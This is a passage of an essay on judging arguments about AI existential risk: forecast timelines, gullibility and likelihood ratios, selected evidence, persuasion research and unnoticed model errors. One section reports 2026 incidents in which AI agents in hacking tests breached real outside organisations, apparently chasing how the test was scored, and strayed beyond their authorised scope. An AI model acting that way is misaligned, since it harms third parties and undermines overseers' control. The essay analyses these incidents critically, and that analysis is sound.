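| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
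|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, before the METR report | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
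| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since a company could replace its researchers with AI well before AI outdid nearly every lawyer and accountant. The panel also answered before METR's report came out. The rest is real disagreement, and the early dates deserve some suspicion. In August, the AI Futures forecasters admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that they didn't know what task length an AI would have to handle to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. Three months later they changed their forecasts sharply because of a report whose best evidence they could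 not see.

Christiano has also changed his view. According to Zvi, he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

The objection that AI risk is "too far off" is hard to defend even for a sceptic who rejects all the early dates. If the median date is 2050, half of the probability lies earlier, and many people now in mid-career will still be working in 2050. Distance is still a reason to doubt particular predictions about how advanced AI will behave, but it is no longer much of a reason to postpone the research.

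### What one's own work with AI suggests

The AI systems that Krueger's sceptic trained in 2019 were "dumb as doorknobs", and he couldn't believe they would outwit him in a few years. Few people who work with AI would describe the systems of 2026 that way. The heuristic was poor even in 2019, because it judged an argument about later systems by what systems could do at the time.

Experience can also make AI progress look more alarming than it is. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reported that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR's own estimate for the company was a speed-up of about 2 times. People outside the companies can instead underestimate progress, because they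 judge by older models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only when one includes models that the companies have not released.

By late 2026, a sceptic can put the heuristic more reasonably by saying that the systems he uses are clever but do what he asks. Thousands of uneventful hours of use are some evidence about the systems' goals, rather than their abilities. This evidence is weaker if a system with slightly wrong goals would be equally helpful, as Grace's company would be pleased for a while with a machine that maximised its revenue. The sceptic also has to weigh it against cases where systems did not do what people asked.

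### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation* reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

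A sceptic can reply that none of this is evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were in hacking tests, where they were told to break into systems, and they attacked the wrong targets. Nobody died, and people stopped them. Companies run enormous numbers of agents, and the public hears about the few that go wrong. Software has always done unintended damage, and people haven't taken that as a reason to think it would end the world.

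Most of this is correct, and it shows why people should compare the incidents with Grace's three steps rather than with her conclusion. The incidents bear most directly on her first step, that advanced systems will be goal-directed. Agents that pursue a score by means nobody authorised are goal-directed in the sense the argument needs, although they are not superhuman. The incidents also support part of the second step, because they show that developers can't yet reliably train a system to respect the limits they intend. They hardly support the rest of that step, that the system's goals would lead to a world about as bad as an empty one. Wanting a good test score becomes dangerous only if a much more capable system would seize control to get one.

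The evidence is mixed on the third step, that such systems could take control from people. People did regain control, as one would expect with systems of this strength. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This delay counts somewhat against one of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

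Suppose a sceptic gives the three steps probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Her estimate for the whole argument is then 4%. If the incidents persuade her to raise the first two probabilities to 80% and 50%, her estimate doubles to 8%. Even if she became certain of the first two steps, it would rise only to 20%, the probability she gives the third step, a successful takeover. She can take the incidents seriously and remain a sceptic, as long as her doubts are about the third step and she has reasons for them.

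The incidents also test Shah's optimism, which depended on warning signs appearing and AI researchers not ignoring them. OpenAI responded to the signs by pausing some of its training and shelving a model, while Anthropic's progress was speeding up even though its chief executive had called for a slower pace. In 2020, Shah identified the likely crux of his disagreement with pessimists. He expected researchers to actually solve the problems that appeared, while pessimists expected patches that would stop working as the systems grew more powerful.

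## Arguments the reader cannot fully judge

Anyone who accepts or rejects a step in the case for AI risk relies on their own ability to tell a good argument from a bad one. Yudkowsky's principle requires that ability, but it is hard for people to tell whether they have it. One commenter on his essay thought people are fairly bad at deciding whether they know enough to judge an argument in someone else's field.

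### What being convinced is worth

A reader can't observe the quality of an argument directly. She notices only that it convinced her, which is a piece of evidence like any other and has a likelihood ratio:

P(she is convinced | claim true) / P(she is convinced | claim false)

A reader's gullibility is how often she finds the argument for a false claim convincing. Suppose her prior for a claim is 5%, and arguments for true claims convince her 90% of the time. If her gullibility is 10%, the ratio of the two rates is 9, and a convincing argument should raise her estimate to about 32%. If her gullibility is 60%, the ratio is 1.5, and her estimate should rise only to about 7%. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true, and she is convinced of 45 of those in either case, but the number of false claims she is convinced of rises from 95 to 570.

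She may feel equally sure in both cases, so the strength of the feeling is no guide to how much she should trust it.

Gullibility also weakens screening. In the earlier example of an expert who endorses claims, a listener who knew that an argument was good could ignore the expert. Suppose she knows only that it seems good to her. A careful reader finds 90% of good arguments convincing and 10% of bad ones, and a gullible reader 90% and 60%. With the other figures unchanged, the claim is true with these probabilities:

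| What the reader knows | Careful reader | Gullible reader |
|---|---|---|
| The argument convinces her | 74% | 56% |
| It convinces her and the expert endorses the claim | 78% | 69% |
| It convinces her and the expert does not endorse the claim | 54% | 31% |

The expert's endorsement alone was worth 65%. The gullible reader therefore learns more from the expert's opinion than from reading the argument herself, and she should still give that opinion a lot of weight afterward.

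### Learned helplessness

Lack of expertise is the most obvious cause of gullibility. The blogger Scott Alexander described its effect on him in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had ever believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals won him back, and this went on for several rounds.

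Alexander broke out of this by reading other cranks. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, and others traced it to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. All four theories seemed practically proven to him. Since they were incompatible, he was gullible enough to find at least three false theories convincing.

He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and stop weighing such arguments. If somebody brings him a good one about the early Bronze Age, he says, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. He justifies this by saying that such arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1 for him. But a ratio of 1 means he should keep his prior, which for an unusual theory may be small but not zero. Someone who gave AI existential risk a 5% chance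 before reading the arguments, and finds she can't judge them, should still give it 5%.

In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander says he applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most other cases. He accepts that the policy has a drawback. People who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but only they can discover that everybody is wrong about something.

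Some of his readers thought he was giving up too early. One had been confused about advanced AI, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends in the field. She still didn't fully understand it, but she knew far more than before. She pointed out that an outsider can check quite a lot. An outsider can see that a claim that needs five assumptions is less likely than a claim that needs one, that a trial with 15 subjects is weaker than one with 15,000, or that a diet book contains an arithmetic mistake. Somebody replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident in their judgement and believed that global warming was a hoax.

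Another reader had followed the debate between creationists and biologists, and found that it became clear who was right after enough replies and counter-replies. Alexander answered that evolution is a special case, because experts have rebutted creationist arguments point by point. Historians rarely do that for pseudohistory. AI risk falls in between. Grace and others have published detailed objections to the case for it, but many people who find the idea silly have never written down why, so a reader who follows the exchange to its end may still not have seen the best reply.

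### Opponents who have heard it all before

A person can also lose an argument because the other side has had more practice. An AI researcher once stopped at a vegan campaigner's table, partly to find out how it feels to be the target of advocacy. The researcher was sympathetic to veganism and open to persuasion. The campaigner knew far more about the health effects, and said that after thousands of these conversations he had a response to basically every argument. The researcher realised that this was probably true, but that it didn't make the campaigner right.

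A campaigner who has answered every objection many times will usually have a reply whether or not his conclusion is true, so a passer-by's failure to refute him is weak evidence for it. One researcher had been on both sides of such conversations. When arguing the campaigner's side, the researcher had a reply to everything and was baffled that nobody was convinced, but later turned out to be wrong, and the people who weren't persuaded had been using sound heuristics.

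Those heuristics are hard to defend aloud because they sound like fallacies. "You would say that, you run the charity" is an attack on the person, "people like you have been wrong before" is guilt by association, and "the experts don't agree with you" is an appeal to authority. All three are invalid as steps in a proof but may still be useful evidence, with likelihood ratios well away from 1. Someone losing an argument at a street stall is unlikely to explain that distinction. So a sceptic who can't answer a point about machine goals and cites the record of failed prophecies instead isn't necessarily being evasive.

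A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* wrote in 2024 that popular cranks are so skilled at rhetoric that most experts have little chance against them in a debate. Listeners overestimate how much of the technical detail they can follow. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a listener who checks only part of the argument may miss it. Cranks are also good at pointing to parts of the expert's case that only look flawed.

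The researcher suspected that with enough preparation somebody could reach the campaigner's position for almost any false belief, including a flat Earth. Somebody replied that refuting a flat-earther doesn't require answering his every objection. One fact he can't explain, such as airliners flying over the poles, is enough. This approach suits AI risk quite well because the case depends on all its main premises, so a sceptic needn't win every exchange if she can show that one premise is probably false. The researcher also didn't recommend relying on heuristics forever, since somebody who rejects every surprising claim will usually be right but will eventually reject an important one that is true.

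### Selected arguments

Arguments can mislead even a competent reader if someone has chosen which ones she sees. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs help a little in guessing which, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer sells his services to whichever owner pays more, writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, and then lists above it every sign that favours box B. Each sign is genuine, but he would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so his conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid him.

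What should a listener do with the signs themselves? Yudkowsky takes this up in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips. Three possible reasons give very different results:

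| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| He decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed | 89% |
| He picked any three heads, and would have done so whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| He reported every head there was | 6% |

In the last case, the other seven flips were tails. The listener hears the same true sentence each time, so checking that it is true won't help her. She also has to ask what she would have heard if the coin had favoured tails.

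A reader assessing AI risk has to ask how good a case she would expect to find if the danger were negligible. Clever people have worked on the arguments for more than twenty years, so she should expect some impressive ones either way. The case should move her only to the extent that it is better than the one she would expect if the danger were negligible. Impressive arguments can be selected without anyone being dishonest. People repeat the arguments that gripped their friends, and a reader who meets the subject online gets the versions that survived the most retelling. Sceptical arguments are selected in the same way among their own audience.

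Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in the comments that a listener's belief should start at 50% and rise with each point the clever arguer makes, because each one rules out the possibility that he had already run out. It should drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because he has no more points to make. Another commenter added that a weak opening should lower the listener's belief sooner, since people usually begin with their best material.

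Selected arguments still provide some evidence. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that for many false claims, even a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. If he usually can, the listener is "convinced by the wrong things". How much selection weakens the evidence therefore depends on how gullible the listener is.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that its evidence was selected. Somebody who is annoyed by an argument probably already knows the subject and her own side's best points, so she has no reason to imagine that a lot of unseen evidence would support her. This warning applies to sceptics who have followed the debate for years, but a newcomer who has heard only one side should be suspicious and listen to the other. Courts assume that two biased advocates will together bring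 out all the evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as having one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. AI risk has more than two. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive, and a debate between a pessimist and one kind of optimist could leave out the other three.

### What advocates leave unsaid

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Robin Hanson wrote that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. This is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if nobody were trying to persuade. Somebody may worry about AI because of years of conversations, or a feel for how training runs go wrong, or because everybody she respects is worried, but write down only the three or four considerations that fit in an essay.

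This undermines the picture in which the truth shapes the argument and the argument shapes the expert's belief, because the argument on the page isn't the one that produced the belief. Refuting the essay doesn't refute the expert's unwritten reasons, and a reader who finds it persuasive still can't tell whether those reasons are better evidence or merely the opinions of friends. A bad essay still counts somewhat against its author, since people trust an expert partly because they expect her to reason well when she explains herself.

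Yudkowsky said Hanson was "surely" right, but thought that people trust authority too much by default when they can judge at least part of an argument. Experts follow one another, and errors in mathematics go unnoticed. He therefore recommended relying more on argument wherever possible. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many separate observations that somebody who tries to check them all will do even worse than somebody who tries to work out which authority to trust.

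The logic of the case for AI risk is short, so an educated reader can see for herself whether Grace's three steps lead to the conclusion, which she can't do with global warming. But as with global warming, she needs a lot of specialist knowledge to judge how likely each step is, including knowledge of training methods and computer security. Expert opinion should therefore affect her view of the steps much more than her view of the logic.

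### Dismissing an argument without finding the flaw

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends something close to Alexander's policy. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), he argues that a person who knows a conclusion is false can know that an argument for it is misleading, even if every step seems compelling and she can't say what is wrong with it. A schoolchild who sees a clever proof that 1 equals 2 is right to go on believing in arithmetic, even if he never finds the line that divides by zero. Fantl concludes that people shouldn't approach such arguments with an open mind, if that means being willing to lower their confidence, and that sometimes they shouldn't engage with them at all.

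He adds, more surprisingly, that lacking expertise can help. Suppose an expert would find 90% of the flaws in arguments of some kind, and a novice only 10%. The expert is 10 times as likely to find nothing if the argument is sound than if it is flawed, so finding nothing raises a 5% prior that it is sound to about 34%. For the novice, the ratio is only about 1.1, and 5% becomes 5.5%. She would probably have missed any flaw, so she learns almost nothing from not finding one.

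The obvious objection is that this permits dogmatism. Saul Kripke turned the objection into a puzzle, which Gilbert Harman discussed in *Thought* (1973). If I know something is true, then I know that all evidence against it is misleading, so it seems I may decide now to ignore any such evidence in future. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge, and with it the permission to ignore the evidence. Fantl can accept that, because he claims only that knowledge often survives an argument one can't answer. But he permits only people who really know something to dismiss such arguments, and people who wrongly think they know, such as members of a doomsday sect, will dismiss them too.

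The more important limit for AI risk is that the sceptic can use Fantl's defence only if she already knows the conclusion is false. Nobody doubts that 1 and 2 are different numbers, so even a likelihood ratio of a thousand would hardly matter. The record of failed prophecies gives the sceptic only a low base rate, perhaps 1%, and someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance of happening doesn't know that it won't. Fantl's point about novices still justifies her in not raising her estimate much when she can't find the flaw in an argument, but it doesn't justify lowering her estimate to zero.

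### Looking it up

People usually advise somebody who can't judge a claim to search for more information. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments on popular news stories. In the first, 3,006 Americans saw articles within 48 hours of publication, and six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before deciding whether an article was true. Those participants were 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article, a relative increase of 19%.

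In the second experiment, 1,010 people judged a false article, searched online, then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% now called it true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed in the other direction. The effect was about as large for articles published three to six months earlier, when fact-checkers had had time to respond, and for articles about COVID-19.

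In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded the results Google returned. The effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects that few reliable sources have covered. Unreliable sites copy stories from one another and use the same distinctive phrases, so a reader who searches for one of those phrases finds what looks like confirmation.

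Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources. It therefore seems to have made them readier to believe a story whether or not it was true, which affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of people believe the true stories and 30% believe the false ones. If searching adds six points to both figures, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8, so people's belief becomes slightly weaker evidence that a story is true, even though they have done some research.

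*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result from a smaller sample. After 104 participants searched online, their credibility score for the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Searching is therefore not always harmful, and neither study asked people to spend weeks with a technical argument. The danger Aslett and colleagues found is still relevant to AI risk. Somebody who searches for the special vocabulary of a small community will mostly find pages by its members, and their agreement may add little evidence beyond the first page she read.

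### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had chosen the proposals themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants' ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

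The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours and showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but limiting the AI to the debaters' own message length and speed closed it. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words at a time, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, rather than about 12.

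Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

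These persuaders were clever arguers in Yudkowsky's sense, because their conclusions were fixed before they began arguing. The policy proposals weren't true or false, so the experiment can't measure how gullible anyone was. But if accuracy makes so little difference to how persuasive a conversation is, being convinced by one is little evidence that what was said in it was true. The links between claims and persuasion are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why conversations with more claims are more persuasive. People may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and also finds that including many facts mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener or using a larger model.

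When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Reading a long essay about AI risk is different from chatting with a stranger about British policy, but many of the best-known essays are very long and full of facts. A reader impressed by one should check whether its facts support the premises she doubted, because well-sourced details about computer chips, however many, aren't evidence about what goals an AI will have.

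### How readers can test themselves

A reader can estimate how gullible she is by going back to settled disputes in the same field, reading both sides as they stood at the time, and counting how often each side convinces her. If the winners convince her in nine disputes out of ten and the losers in three, her ratio is 3, and being convinced should raise her probability from 5% to about 14%. Ten disputes is a small sample, and her ratio may be lower on open questions, which are probably harder than settled ones.

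A reader could test her ability to spot gaps in an argument on the early debate about how suddenly AI would overtake humans. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel says that the early-2000s arguments for a sudden jump had significant gaps because they didn't address many possible reasons to expect slower progress. When other people later published such reasons, several readers changed their minds. She can read the early essays and ask whether she would have noticed what was missing. However, Garfinkel doesn't claim that everybody now rejects a sudden jump, so the dispute is only partly settled. Hindsight also makes the gaps easier to see, so it would be better if a friend picked disputes whose outcome she doesn't know.

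She can also repeat Alexander's accidental experiment by reading the best case for near-certain doom and the best case for near-certain safety. An AI system will write both in a minute. If each convinces her while she is reading it, she should not rely on the feeling of being convinced by either one.

A reader can also test an argument by rewording it. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replaced "self-driving car" with "pre-driven car", to stress that engineers had written the rules in advance, and reworded other claims about AI similarly. The writer then no longer found any argument for AI risk convincing. The exercise is useful even though "pre-driven" is a poor description of the agents of 2026, whose developers did not foresee what they would do. If an argument is convincing only when it says that a machine "wants" or "decides" things, its appeal may come from the wording. Grace's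 first step passes this test, because a reader can restate it as a claim about systems that select whatever actions lead to a particular outcome.

Before reading a new argument, a reader can write down how strong a case she would expect if its conclusion were false, which makes it harder to be impressed by ordinary competence. A reader who does badly on all these tests has learned nothing about AI. She should stay close to the estimate she had before reading, which is 5% or 10% if she took it from the surveys of researchers.

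## Errors that nobody has noticed

For more than 30 years, competent biologists thought that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, when the right number is 46. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this miscount to illustrate how long a mistake can survive. Even a reader who is very hard to fool may find nothing wrong with any step of the case for AI existential risk, and the case may still contain a model error, which is a flaw that neither its author nor its critics have seen.

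### The other half of an estimate

An argument that puts the risk of a catastrophe at some figure really gives the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the overall probability of the catastrophe, H, we also need to know how likely the argument is to be unsound, and how likely the catastrophe is in that case:

P(H) = P(H | sound) × P(sound) + P(H | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

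Ord and colleagues think one flaw in a thousand is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the top ones. An argument can also be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although the sums are simple and lives depend on them.

The paper is mainly about tiny probabilities, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. Doubt about the argument pushes these estimates up and, for the same reason, pushes very high estimates down. For moderate estimates, the paper describes the correction as negligible, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%, but that assumes the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. Few people would give odds of 999 to 1 that a forecast about the goals of future machines contains no serious error. For AI risk, the second half of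 the formula can therefore outweigh the first.

Heuristics still matter after someone has read the technical arguments, because an argument may contain an error that nobody has noticed. The reader has to estimate how likely the disaster is if the argument is wrong, and she can't get that estimate from the argument itself. She has to use whatever else she knows, including base rates, long trends and the opinions of people who reached their views in some other way. The argument can make this other evidence unnecessary only when she is estimating the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound.

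The formula also applies to arguments that AI can't possibly threaten humanity. If there is a 10% chance that such an argument is flawed, and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 2%, not zero.

### Where King's 60% comes from

In the comments on *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, King guessed that the risk would be about 99% on Yudkowsky's model of AI progress, and gave that model a 20% chance of being right. He then added 40 percentage points for the possibility that the model is wrong but AI causes an existential catastrophe for a different reason. Those 40 points come from the 80% of cases in which the model is wrong, so he was implicitly putting the risk in those cases at one half:

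0.99 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.60

If a sceptic accepts King's other figures but puts the risk at 2% when the model is wrong, the total falls to about 21%. The table shows how much the total depends on each guess.

| Risk if Yudkowsky's model is wrong | Model has a 5% chance of being right | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 21% | 41% |
| 10% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 52% | 60% | 70% |

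Two thirds of King's 60% estimate comes from cases in which Yudkowsky is wrong. Completely refuting Yudkowsky would therefore lower King's estimate only to 50%, while the sceptic's would fall from 21% to 2%. People who argue about whether one famous argument works can thus miss most of their disagreement.

The 99% is also uncertain, because it is King's reading of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky avoids giving numbers, partly because his estimates have been so unstable, according to Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Harms also guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure, but only on the condition that somebody builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in making AI safe. If governments might ban the technology, or researchers might find the breakthrough in time, the overall figure should be lower than 99%, even for someone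 who accepts the whole theory.

King's 20% is easier to discuss if we split it up. Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. The case for AI risk involves very little calculation. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that the general theory of goal-directed systems is adequate, and a 40% chance that, if it is, it correctly describes the systems companies will build. Multiplying the two gives King's 20%, and the reader also knows which of the two estimates an experiment on current AI systems could change.

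### What should fix the second figure

King used 50% for the second figure, but his post suggests a much lower one. Bob hears that if the theory of AI doom is wrong, AI may still harm people in a way it didn't predict. He answers that the 12,000-year trend makes safety the default, and that AI has so far tended to become more useful. If that is right, the second figure should be close to zero. But the trend's formula breaks down in 2047, and King admitted that without the trend, Bob has no reason to expect a good future even if the theory is wrong.

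One commenter thought that, on Yudkowsky's view, being wrong would bring "little comfort", because a mistake about how intelligence works is very unlikely to make the problem easier. Mistakes in engineering also tend to make things worse. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

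The comment is persuasive about the engineering problem of building a safe superintelligence. Most surprises will hurt that effort, since a complicated project can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. The comment is less persuasive about the prediction that an AI system will take over the world, because a takeover is also a complicated project that surprises could ruin. Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology were wrong, and the world turned out less dramatic than he expected.

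The same commenter's better suggestion was to ask what other methods there are for analysing the risk and why anyone should trust them. "Yudkowsky is wrong" covers many theories, and the second figure is an average of their risks. Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to Yudkowsky's model, 30% to a view that AI is dangerous but manageable, on which the risk is 30%, and 50% to a view that AI is an ordinary technology, on which the risk is 1%. Her total risk is about 29%. Her risk if Yudkowsky is wrong is 12%, and a critic can ask her about each part of that figure.

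Risk estimates from surveys of AI researchers are too high to use as the formula's second figure, the risk if Yudkowsky is wrong, because some respondents must have thought he might be right and included that possibility in their answers. If a researcher puts the overall risk at 5%, and 3 points of that come from a 3% chance that Yudkowsky is right, the risk if he is wrong is only about 2%. Using 5% as the second figure would count part of the risk twice. If she then read the arguments and raised the chance that he is right from 3% to 20%, her overall estimate would rise to just over 21% without her changing her mind about anything else.

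The second figure should be higher if there are separate arguments for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using backup arguments this way. Its first argument is that any black holes the machine made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would keep an electric charge. If they lost their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one argument doesn't affect the others unless they share it.

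The case for AI risk also has backup arguments. Harms mentions that people could use an obedient AI system to commit a horrific act, and that humans could gradually lose influence to machines without any revolt. Neither possibility requires Yudkowsky to be right about what AI systems will want. A sceptic who puts the second figure at 2% therefore needs reasons to think these risks are small too, and the argument that machines will do what we tell them doesn't address misuse.

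### Was Marxism a fair example?

King argued that persuasive theories fail, citing the Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse. He thought these arguments had probably been strong and intuitive, and asked people to imagine how they would have felt about them at the time. A commenter replied that the arguments had always sounded "handwavey" and asked for one that would have seemed persuasive in the past.

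This is a reasonable request, but hindsight makes it hard to judge the answer. Most readers know that capitalism survived, so they will find gaps that many intelligent people missed. The commenter also needs a standard of rigour that the case for AI risk meets and Marxism doesn't. Grace's three steps are clearer than most political theory, but they aren't a proof. Words such as "goal-directed" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and nobody can measure most of the probabilities. If arguments about whole societies are too loose to count as precedents, people should also put less trust in the loose parts of the case for AI risk.

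The example is weak because King picked a theory that he knew had failed, and one failure doesn't show how often such theories fail. Warnings about the ozone layer and global warming also relied partly on theory, and both dangers were real. King admitted that he hadn't thought very hard about how accurate past theories were, so his 20% is a guess, though perhaps a sensible one.

If Marxism is a good precedent, it also gives him reason to put the second figure in his estimate well below 50%. The theory of collapse failed, and capitalism didn't collapse for any other reason either. It carried on, as Bob would have predicted from his trend.

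### Multiplying the steps

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an unnoticed error. The safety report for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on an analysis that took about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk itself. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed out a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An argument about AI with ten steps, each 5% likely to contain an unnoticed error, would have a 40% chance of being flawed.

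Some people try to deal with this by giving each step of the case a probability. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the case into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied. He got a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. Small changes in the premises are enough to double the total. Six equally likely premises give about 5% if each is 61% likely and about 10% if each is 68% likely, and hardly anyone can tell 61% from 68% by thinking about a premise.

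Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had a 2% chance. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would manage the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

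Yudkowsky thinks people usually go wrong in one of three ways. They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the early stages succeeding, even though a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than they thought. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can list more stages.

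He also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume the earlier stages had gone well, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method's use before anybody called it a fallacy. One commenter said the top forecasters in a well-known forecasting project had used it all the time.

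Another commenter partly defended Yudkowsky. By Kaufman's estimates, a body had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and stored successfully. If that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds at most later stages. Making this kind of adjustment properly for some 30 separate probabilities is very hard. The multiplication rule is correct, but people rarely have the right numbers to put into it.

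### An estimate of 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Harms wrote a long reply that lists the blogger's five ways humanity could escape. The blogger estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the previous ones had failed.

| Way to escape | Chance that it works | Risk that remains |
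|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see near-misses and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

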